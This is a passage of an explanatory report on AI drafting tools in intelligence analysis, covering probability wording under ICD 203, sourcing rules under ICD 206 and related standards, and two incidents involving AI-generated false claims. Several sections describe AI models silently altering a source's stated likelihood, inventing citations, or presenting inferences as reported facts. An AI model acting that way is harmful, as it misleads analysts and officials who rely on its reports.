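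This could distort a summary of intelligence reporting. Suppose a source thinks it "probable" that Kestria has moved its missiles, but the model learned in training that Kestria keeps them at one base. The model may weaken "probable" to "possible" without telling the analyst. Petridis and colleagues tested probability words on their own, not in statements, so their results do not show whether newer models still do this.

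### Choosing a word for a known number

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked which phrase best described the chance that the next one would fall below a certain height. GPT-4 did much better than chance but was often inconsistent. Telling it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance on only one of four measures.

A newer experiment resembles the lexicon more closely. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4, choose from seven likelihood terms ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models saw 100 simulated predictions at a time, in settings that ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations. They usually chose the same term when they saw the same input again, but they did not reliably choose terms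 for higher likelihood as the probability rose, and changing only the setting could change their choice. When the researchers supplied the summary figures instead of leaving the models to work them out, the setting mattered less, but the models still matched words to numbers poorly.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem. It checks whether stronger words go with higher numbers and deducts marks if a model doesn't use all seven terms. The terms come from the IPCC, the climate panel, which reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for chances of 1% or less and "virtually certain" for 99% or more. The simulated likelihoods ran only from 5% to 95%, so a model that followed the IPCC's definitions exactly would have lost marks for leaving out both terms. Most of the nine models were also small.

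The prompts in that experiment listed the words without their percentages, so the models had to supply the definitions themselves. There seems to be no public test of which words a model chooses when given ICD 203's full table. The table would probably help a great deal when the number is already known, because a strong model would only have to see that 78, for example, lies between 55 and 80. An agency could run this test in an afternoon by giving its tool the table and every whole percentage from 1 to 99, in several contexts and within drafts of realistic length, and counting the wrong words.

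### Choosing a word for the model's own estimate

The table helps less when the model has to judge its own uncertainty. Researchers call a model's wording "faithful" if it sounds as sure as the model is. They usually measure how sure the model is by how often its answers to the same question agree. If 60% of the answers agree with a statement but its wording sounds 90% certain, the 30-point gap gives the statement a score of 0.7 out of 1. A model that always sounds sure scores about 0.5 when its scores are averaged evenly over all levels of actual certainty.

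*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The best simple request to express uncertainty raised the range to 0.50–0.62, and more elaborate prompts, such as worked examples or step-by-step instructions, added at most about 0.08. The researchers' own prompts, which ask a model to reflect on how sure it is before answering, did better, raising faithfulness by up to 61%.

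Each model might use probability words consistently but with its own meanings, and an agency could then compile a dictionary for each one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence when it used that phrase. With GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on questions of a different kind, so a dictionary compiled from economic questions might fail on questions about missile tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of certainty.

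Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built dictionaries that assign each probability phrase a value fitted to how often the answers containing it were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value for "very likely" was 36%, compared with 85% in human studies, and the value for "likely" was zero. These figures do not show what the words meant in GPT-4o's answers, and the zero probably reflects a few wrong answers in a small sample. But the fitted values predicted errors better than human definitions did, which is a reason not to assume that a model's "very likely" can be read as 85%.

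Further training works better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, used a fixed table to add an uncertainty phrase that matched how often the answers agreed, and trained the model on the results. Faithfulness rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three small models, with little loss of accuracy.

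This research has two limitations for an intelligence agency. First, the scoring generally follows ordinary usage. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, a second model rates phrases by how decisive people find them, so a tool that followed ICD 203 exactly could score worse. Second, the studies mostly use questions that already have a correct answer. Agreement between repeated answers is a reasonable measure of certainty for those questions, but for a future event it measures only how stable the estimate is.

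### A number first, then a lookup

Alternatively, the model can return a number, and a few lines of code can insert the standard's term for the band that contains it. The same number then always produces the same word, whatever the subject or the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a related system that measures a model's certainty separately, picks a suitable phrase from a list and rewrites the answer to include it. This system consistently did better than prompting alone.

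Three neighbouring estimates show what the code has to settle.

| Estimate | ICD 203 band | Term | Middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 5–20% | very unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20% | 5–20% and 20–45% | very unlikely or unlikely | 12.5% or 32.5% |
| 21% | 20–45% | unlikely | 32.5% |

The directive allows either term at 20%, but code needs a rule for choosing between them. An obvious rule is to put each shared end point in the lower band, as Eikema and colleagues did in their own table. Under ICD 203, this would make 20% "very unlikely" and 80% "likely". But a 20% chance that Kestria tests a missile is also an 80% chance that it does not, so the same judgement would be "very unlikely to test" or "likely not to test", depending on how the analyst phrased the question.

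Giving each shared end point to the narrower band avoids this. Then 20% is "very unlikely" and 80% "very likely", 45% and 55% are both "roughly even chance", and 5% and 95% go to the bands at the ends of the scale. The rule also reduces the error for readers who take a word to mean the middle of its band. At 20%, they would be off by 7.5 points with "very unlikely" and by 12.5 with "unlikely". Some agencies might prefer "unlikely" for a dangerous event because it is a stronger warning, but then the word would depend on the event's seriousness as well as its likelihood. An agency would have to adopt any such rule itself, since ODNI has not set one.

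The code should round before it looks up the word. Otherwise, an estimate of 20.4% could appear in the record as 20% but in the draft as "unlikely". It also needs to send anything below 1% or above 99% to the analyst, because the American table has no term for those values. On the British Yardstick, 19% and 20% are both "highly unlikely", but 21% falls in a gap between two terms.

A lookup also turns small random changes into different words. If a tool's answers average 19% with a standard deviation of five points, about 42% of single runs will exceed 20%, changing the draft's wording from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Averaging several runs reduces this but cannot eliminate it near a boundary, so the code could alert the analyst whenever an estimate is within a point or two of a boundary.

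A model that then edits the prose might replace "very unlikely" with "improbable" for variety. In ordinary English that is a small change, but ICD 203 defines "improbable" as 20–45%, so the edit would move the judgement into another band. A second check should compare the likelihood terms in the finished text with the recorded numbers.

Looking up the standard's term for a probability does not make the probability itself more accurate. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared ways of measuring certainty in 23 open models answering multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers and then by verbal phrases. The percentages the models stated were the worst calibrated, and they were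 often multiples of five. These were small and medium-sized models judging whether their own answers were right, so the result does not directly apply to a specialised forecasting system. It is still a good reason to take the number from a method with a tested record instead of asking the drafting model for a percentage in passing.

### What "high confidence" means in an AI draft

A lookup table can supply the likelihood word, but no equivalent table exists for confidence levels. The phrase "high confidence" in an AI draft could mean any of three things.

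| What the phrase reports | What would make it high |
|---|---|
| The model's own certainty | The model gives the same answer each time |
| The analyst's view | The analyst has studied the evidence and finds the reasoning sound |
| A rating of the evidence | Good, independent sources and few assumptions |

ICD 203 covers the analyst's view and the evidence, not the model's certainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains that if a model's wording faithfully reflects its certainty, "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer again. This can be true even when the answer is wrong.

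Suppose the tool reads four reports that Kestria is preparing a missile test. Each time it is run, it gives a probability of 77%, 78% or 79% and writes, "We have high confidence in this judgement." The sentence accurately describes the stability of the tool's estimates, but all four reports repeat the account of one defector who left the country two years ago. A reader will assume that the evidence is strong, when a proper rating of it would be low. An analyst in a hurry may approve the sentence because it looks exactly like one an analyst would write.

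Models may also be bad at rating the evidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had their models describe how certain each simulated prediction was, on a scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The correct answer depended on how much data lay behind the prediction, and counting data points is simpler than judging whether a defector is reliable. The models still did substantially worse at this than at describing likelihood.

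An agency can keep these meanings apart by giving them different names. The tool could report how much its estimates vary as "repeated estimates ranged from 77% to 79%", without using the word "confidence". It could also list facts about the evidence, such as the number of independent sources, the age of their information and the assumptions the judgement depends on. An analyst can check each of these against the reporting before choosing a confidence level, which isn't possible if the tool gives only a rating of "high".

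## Can an AI draft meet the sourcing rules?

A list of evidence helps an analyst check a judgement only if each source on it exists, supports the draft's claim and is independent of the others. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) sets out the American sourcing rules. An AI tool can easily produce the endnotes and reliability statements that this directive calls for, but getting their content right is harder. In 2026 an AI-assisted report with a false claim about a ship's cargo nearly led American forces to board the ship.

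### What the rules require

ICD 206 applies to product types that agencies designate, all based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. It provides three main ways to describe sources.

| Element | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | required | a numbered endnote with the source's originator, date, classification and a unique identifier |
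| Source descriptor | required, in the text or the endnote | what affects this source's quality, such as its access, motives, age or possible deception |
| Source summary statement | strongly encouraged | strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, which matter most, and which agree or conflict |

An analyst must add an endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on one. An estimate of the chance of a Kestrian missile test therefore needs endnotes whether the draft gives it as "likely" or as 78%. Each note should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. If a reader who opened the source would not see why it is relevant, the text must explain why.

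An AI tool can easily break some of the finer rules in ICD 206. ICD 206 tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources, so a tool that cites all 40 documents it retrieved does not comply. Descriptors for intelligence and diplomatic sources must come from the source documents, and an analyst who changes one substantially must say so and explain why. Language models paraphrase readily, and a tool that turned "indirect access, uneven reporting record" into "an established source" would break this rule and make the evidence look stronger.

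ICD 203's third tradecraft standard adds that readers must be able to tell reported information from the analyst's own contribution. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions from information, analysis and assumptions. The Kestrian assessment might contain one of each:

| Sentence in the draft | Type |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from 4 June show fuel trucks at the launch site. | reported information |
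| Kestria still fuels its missiles only shortly before a test. | assumption |
| Kestria is likely to test a missile before 30 June. | judgement |

The assumption connects the trucks to the forecast, so the draft should identify it as an assumption and explain what would change if it were wrong. If an AI tool wrote all three sentences in the same flat tone and put an endnote after each, the assumption would look like something a source had reported.

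### The 2024 standard on citing AI

On 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, which replaced a non-public 2017 document, according to Federal News Network. It covers publicly available information, commercially available information (such as data that companies sell) and open-source intelligence, which analysts derive from the other two. The 2024 version was the first to include rules for citing AI, according to Pangea Research's guide to the standard. The standard's definition of AI covers both a program that identifies vehicles in satellite images and a chatbot that summarises reports.

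According to Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01*, analysts must record an AI tool's name, model version, relevant parameters and performance, and the origin of its training data. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for a generative AI source, which names an invented platform, "TalkXYZ", and gives the full prompt. The prompt requests a formal report on Beijing and ends "Include citations from National Geographic."

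The sample descriptor is useful because it includes the prompt, and the same model can give very different answers to different prompts. But asking for citations does not ensure that they are real. The descriptor also leaves out the model's answer and the documents behind it, so a reader could repeat the question and still not know what the analyst had read.

The other fields suit image recognition better than drafting. Zubic's examples of performance measures are precision and recall. For a program that detects missile launchers, precision is the share of its detections that are real launchers, and recall is the share of real launchers it detects. Neither measure has an obvious meaning for a paragraph about Kestria's intentions. The share of claims supported by their citations would be more informative. Commercial developers also seldom disclose all their training data, so an agency may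 have little to enter in that field.

The standard applies to numeric estimates. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open-source intelligence, told GovCIO Media & Research, for its article *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, that analysts who use an AI's inferences, judgements or scores can now cite them and how the AI determined them, "with the right specs underneath them". A 78% estimate from an AI tool is such a score, so its citation should identify both the tool and the reports it used.

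The sourcing rules are less clear for an AI tool that works only on classified reports. MeriTalk lists all-source products, which combine secret and open material, among those the standard covers, but the standard is still about public and commercial information. ODNI's separate directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, partly fills this gap. It requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Most of ICD 505 does not apply to a free public chatbot that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

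### How an AI draft can break the rules

A language model can cite a report that does not exist, because it can generate a plausible report number as easily as a real one. Software can catch most invented citations by looking up every identifier and comparing the title, originator and date with the database entry. This check should happen before anyone else receives the draft, because many intelligence reports have restricted circulation, and a reader who can't find a report may assume that they lack clearance when it does not exist.

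Systems that retrieve documents before answering are less prone to inventing sources, especially if the software lets them cite only what they retrieved. They can still cite a real document for a claim it does not support. Suppose an imagery report describes trucks "of a type that can carry fuel", and the draft cites it for "fuel deliveries". The identifier is correct and the subject matches, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the claim with the passage. A draft can also misdate information. If a report from June describes a conversation in March, ICD 206 requires a descriptor that makes the difference clear. An AI draft that describes Kestria's plans "as of June" would hide that the information is three months old.

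An inference can also turn into a reported fact as text passes from one summary to another. A source says that Kestria's engineers have cancelled their leave. An AI summary adds that this suggests a missile test, and a draft based on the summary then reads "reporting indicates preparations for a test", although no source reported any preparations. Because the endnote leads to a real and relevant document, a hurried reviewer may miss the change. Reviewers can catch it by applying ICD 203's distinction to each sentence, checking whether it gives what the source said or an inference from it.

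The hardest fault to see on the page is several citations that trace back to one origin. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that Kestria is preparing a test, and a report of preparations is twice as probable if they are real as if they are not. Each independent report doubles the odds:

- One report gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.
- Four independent reports give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

If all four reports repeat one defector's account, as in the earlier example, the correct probability is still about 67%, so the draft should use "likely". A tool that counted the reports as four separate sources would write "very likely", and that judgement would be wrong even if every endnote were accurate.

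Under ICD 206, analysts should preferably cite the most original source, and the summary statement should identify sources that are "meaningfully corroborative". Pangea Research reports that ICS 206-01 goes further for public and commercial data. If the provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and any changes or additions. AI makes it more important to trace information to its original source, because an agency's database may come to hold both a report and several machine-written summaries of it, and a later search could retrieve them all as if they were separate sources.

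### How often citations fail

Published error rates vary with the task and what counts as an error. In early 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

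In a 2025 Nature Communications paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues checked whether the sources that models cited for medical answers supported each statement, which is closer to the comparison an intelligence reviewer must make. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and current ones may do much better. The tests also used the open web, whereas an agency could restrict its tool to a controlled collection of reports. These percentages are therefore not good forecasts for an AI tool at the CIA. They are a reason to measure how often that tool's citations fail, because even a low failure rate matters in a document with many citations. The table assumes 20 citations that fail independently of one another.

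| Share of citations that are wrong | Average number wrong in a draft | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% |
| 30% | 6 | over 99% |

If a tool's citations are wrong 5% of the time, most drafts of this length will contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, reviewers would have to check 300 randomly chosen citations and find no errors. A second model could do much of the routine checking, but people would still need to check a sample themselves, since both models may misread a passage in the same way.

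### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

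*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

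Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous people, and later coverage adds little independent support. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* and Schuler's article all relay CNN. An AI tool that counted these as three confirmations would make the mistake that ICD 206's preference for original sources should prevent. The retellings also differ. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with discovering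 the problem, then says this analyst's chatbot had made the error, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

The sourcing rules provided several chances to catch the mistake before any aircraft took off, the first when the analyst read the chatbot's answer. An endnote for the cargo should have cited the manifest or an intercepted message, and to write it the analyst would have had to find the passage that identified nuclear components. If there was no such passage, the chatbot had inferred the identification, and ICD 203 required the report to present it as a judgement, with a likelihood and an explanation of the uncertainty.

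A reviewer could have made the same comparison before the report went out. ICS 206-01 requires AI output in open-source work to carry a citation to the chatbot and its prompt, and the reviewer would have learned from that citation where the identification came from. The notice of AI involvement that ICD 505 requires could then have warned recipients to be careful, but without showing them what to check, as an endnote would have.

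It is unclear whether any of these rules bound the analyst. Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 members of the intelligence community, and ICD 206 covers only the product types that those members designate. Schuler relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

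Even where ICD 206 applies, its exception for crises and time-sensitive military operations could have allowed this report. Under that exception, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Forces can board a ship within hours, well before the sources are due. For an AI draft that might lead to the use of force, an agency could keep the exception for minor details but still require someone to open the source behind the central claim before the report is issued.

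### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred away supporters from Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose risk assessment referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place.

Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the reference had come from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he apologised to the committee and corrected his evidence. The reference had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

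ICD 206 does not apply to British police, but its rules help show what went wrong. An endnote for the match would have needed an originator, a date and an identifier that led to a record of the match. An officer who looked for a match report or a fixture list would have found none, and could have removed the claim while the assessment was still a draft. If the officer had cited Copilot instead, members of the advisory group would at least have known that the claim came from a chatbot, and could have checked it in minutes before deciding on the ban.

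A record of how the officer found the match would also have helped later. Guildford gave Parliament the wrong explanation of where the claim came from, and the force took weeks to establish the right one. If the prompt and answer had been on file, he could have found the source before he gave evidence.

The assessment had other faults besides the invented match. Sir Andy Cooke, the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, reviewed the force's advice for the home secretary and found that it had overstated the threat from Maccabi supporters. He also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dutch police disputed what the force said they had reported about violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The force's claims had a real source, so a search for invented citations would not have caught them. ICD 206 requires analysts to keep a record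 of sources such as phone conversations, which would let a reviewer compare a claim with what the other person said.

### Can a model be a source?

ICD 206 defines a source broadly enough to include an AI model. The definition covers any originator or item of information that contributes to the basis for analysis, and its examples include databases and web pages. Pangea Research compares a model to a human source, treating its training data as its access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known faults as its limitations.

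The comparison works for a program that detects launchers in images, since the detection is new information and an agency can measure how often the program is right. It works less well for a chatbot that reports a ship's cargo. A human source may have seen the cargo being loaded, but the chatbot has only documents and whatever it learned in training. If a document identifies the cargo, the endnote should cite that document because it is the more original source. If none does, citing the chatbot shows where the claim came from but provides no evidence that it is true.

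Another objection is that readers may be unable to reproduce the output. The same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, and a vendor may withdraw the model. Some academic style guides therefore treat a chatbot's answer like a private conversation, which readers cannot retrieve. This objection is weaker for intelligence work, because agencies already use written records of conversations that nobody can repeat under identical conditions, such as an officer's notes of what a defector said. ICD 206 already lists a "chat session transcript" among the sources whose record an agency must preserve.

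What to cite depends on what the model contributed.

| What the AI tool contributed | What the draft should cite |
|---|---|
| A fact from a document it retrieved | The document |
| A fact from its training, with no document | Nothing until an analyst finds a source; otherwise delete the fact |
| A detection, score or probability | The tool and the data it used |
| An inference from several reports | The reports, with the inference presented as a judgement |
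| Wording only | No source, but a notice that AI helped draft the text where the rules require one |

A numeric estimate needs citations for both its evidence and its method. Here, the reports are the evidence for a missile test, and the tool is the method used to turn them into 78%. ICD 203's first tradecraft standard covers methods as well as sources, so the draft should also describe how well the tool has performed on similar questions. Pfaff (2026) makes the related point in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate and reliable.

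### The record needed to retrace a claim

An endnote can't hold everything an overseer might need to investigate an error, and ICD 206 discourages long lists of sources. The agency could put a short citation in the product and link it to a fuller record of the AI's work.

| Kept in the record | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|
| Model name, exact version and settings | Whether the agency had tested this version and knew of relevant faults |
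| Full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the question suggested its own answer |
| Searches, and the documents retrieved as they stood that day | What evidence the model received and what it lacked |
| The passage behind each factual claim | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Unedited output, including every run of an estimate | Whether a claim came from the model, and whether 78% was a typical answer |
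| Later changes by people or other software | Where an inference became a fact or a likelihood word changed |

For the Chinese ship, the prompt would show whether the analyst had asked what the cargo was or asked whether it was nuclear. The passages would show whether the manifest or an intercept identified the cargo. The unedited output would show whether the chatbot had expressed doubts that disappeared when the analyst used AI again to write the report.

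The model's explanation would not be an adequate substitute, because it may not match how the model reached its estimate. Zhang and Stadie showed this in experiments with conflicting articles.

ICD 505 supports much of this record. It requires periodic audits, a central registry of the intelligence community's AI models, and traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". With a working registry, an endnote could give a model's registry number instead of repeating its technical details. But the directive does not list what an agency must save for each claim, and "practicable" allows agencies to save less.

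The retention period may also be too short. ICD 206 requires agencies to keep records of changing or temporary sources for at least one year. If a product's judgements cover a stated period, agencies must keep these records for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Serious errors can take longer than a year to investigate. For example, the presidential commission that examined the October 2002 estimate on Iraq reported in March 2005. Text takes up little storage, so an agency could keep the AI record for as long as the finished product, which ICD 206 already requires it to keep as a document of record. Classified prompts and retrieved reports would need the same protection as the originals, and some overseers might need special clearance to read them.

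If a lookup table turns the tool's estimate of 78% into "likely", the record should also keep the number and the version of the table. Otherwise, even an overseer who could trace every fact in the assessment to its source could not tell whether the AI's estimate had been 56% or 79%.

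## How does the form of an estimate change how far people rely on AI?

A full record of an AI tool's work helps people catch errors only if somebody reads it. An analyst who trusts the tool too much won't read it, and one who distrusts every machine will discard good estimates along with bad ones.

Relying too much on automated systems and relying too little on them have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile's automated systems helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified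 a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected the identification. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, stresses instead that the crew had conflicting data about the plane's identity and altitude. When sources conflict, it is hard to know in advance which to reject.

### Two errors and two predictions

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong output despite contrary evidence. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject correct output in favour of their own worse judgement. A format that makes readers more suspicious of every claim reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose 90 of a tool's 100 claims are true, and readers accept 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. They accept 9 false claims and reject 9 true ones, for a total of 18 errors. If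 more cautious wording lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, they accept 7 false claims but reject 27 true ones, for a total of 34 errors. To be useful, a format has to lower acceptance mainly for false claims.

Probabilities need a different measure, because a single event cannot show whether 78% was right. Researchers can instead measure how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

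If an analyst starts at 50%, sees the AI tool's estimate of 78% and revises to 64%, they have moved 14 of the 28 percentage points toward the tool's estimate, which gives its advice a weight of 0.5. The ideal weight depends on how accurate the tool and the analyst have each been in the past.

Reliance is harder to measure this way when the estimate is given in words. Another analyst might start at 50%, see only "likely", take it to mean 68% and adopt that figure. The formula would then give 18/28, or 0.64, even though this analyst accepted the judgement completely. An experiment that compares words with numbers therefore has to ask readers what they thought the words meant.

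One plausible prediction is that numerical estimates increase automation bias because they look like measurements. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, warns that numbers from machines can imply unwarranted precision and that less numerate readers may misinterpret them. It also notes that people treat multiples of five as round numbers, which often stand for approximations. By that convention, an AI tool's "78%" sounds more exact than an analyst's "80%", even though both may rest on the same evidence.

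The other prediction is that numbers reduce automation bias by showing doubt that fluent prose hides. After a well-written paragraph about fuel trucks and satellite images, a reader may feel sure that Kestria will test a missile. "78%" is a reminder that there is a 22% chance it won't. "Likely" also expresses doubt, but a reader can more easily miss it.

### Numbers made officials more cautious

The best test of these predictions on security officials uses human analysts' judgements rather than AI output. For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) recruited 407 students on two advanced military courses. Most were American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials. The students read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces.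 Half saw the probabilities as words and half as percentages. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information, both on seven-point scales. Members of the public did the same online.

| Group | Participants | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, National War College | 208 | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| Officials, Air University | 199 | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
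| Public | 1,458 | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Using numbers did not increase support for acting in any group. The results for the two groups of officials are also more similar than the table suggests. Officials at Air University read only one version of the hostage rescue. Among War College officials who read that version, support for acting fell by 0.92 points (p = 0.03), similar to the fall at Air University. Support for waiting at Air University rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The fall in support for acting and the rise in support for waiting there were each about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

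This is evidence against the fear that giving officials numbers makes them more likely to act, but part of the effect may come from how people interpret words. In that version of the rescue, the researchers translated "likely" as 65%, "very likely" as 80% and "unlikely" as 35%. In Mosteller and Youtz's benchmark, people on average take the same words to mean 69%, 85% and 16%. The table shows what each group would then have thought of the plan.

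| | Percentages shown | Words, as people usually read them |
|---|---|---|
| Hostages are there and come out alive | 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% | 0.69 × 0.85 = 59% |
| Mission harms civilians | 35% | 16% |

The officials who saw numbers may have been more cautious simply because their version of the plan looked worse. If so, the experiment is further evidence that words miscommunicate probabilities, but weaker evidence that numbers make people think harder about risk.

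All participants also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. An AI tool's "78%" may come without that warning, and readers may treat a machine's figure differently from a person's.

In a second experiment, the War College officials and another group from the public estimated probabilities themselves, on 35 questions about foreign policy. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven terms. The gap was 8% with ICD 203's bands as the scoring scale. The main cause was overconfidence. The officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the terms. The difference was not statistically significant among the better-performing half of the officials.

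An analyst with little practice in giving numerical estimates who disagrees with an AI tool's 78% might replace it with 95%, when "very likely" would have done less damage. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

### What people believe about an AI's answers

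In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it internally.

With ordinary explanations, people generally thought the models' multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal probabilities favoured the correct answer about 75–78% of the time. People's ratings did so only 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations left out most of the useful information about the models' uncertainty.

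The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People believed the answers more when the opening phrase expressed more certainty or the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is awkward for an AI draft written to ICD 203, which has to explain its reasoning and the causes of its uncertainty. A long explanation may increase a reader's trust whether the estimate is "likely" or "78%".

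When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to trust. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could see that the AI was unsure but knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. An analyst who can open the source reports has a better chance of finding one. The models in the experiment are old. It also expressed confidence only in words, so it cannot show whether percentages would have worked better.

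More recent papers report mixed effects from showing uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedged wording lowered users' confidence and acceptance without making users more accurate. This resembles the general suspicion in the example of 100 claims. The paper also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affects what people believe about its answers, but that the accuracy people observe has a stronger effect on whether they accept those answers. An analyst who has seen the tool get several forecasts wrong may therefore discount its next estimate of 78%, whatever format it appears in.

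In an experiment with about 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (partial eta squared 0.12, meaning that certainty accounted for 12% of the variance that other factors left unexplained). There was no detectable difference in their confidence whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

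The place where a warning appears may matter as much as its wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three levels of detail in a large experiment:

- Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often.
- Marking it on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches.
- Marking it on the output as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers, as marking relations also did.

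The second result is a particular concern for intelligence work, because a draft that flags its own weak points may look as if somebody has already checked it. Citations can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that they can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim, so the endnotes that ICD 206 requires could reassure a reader who never checks them.

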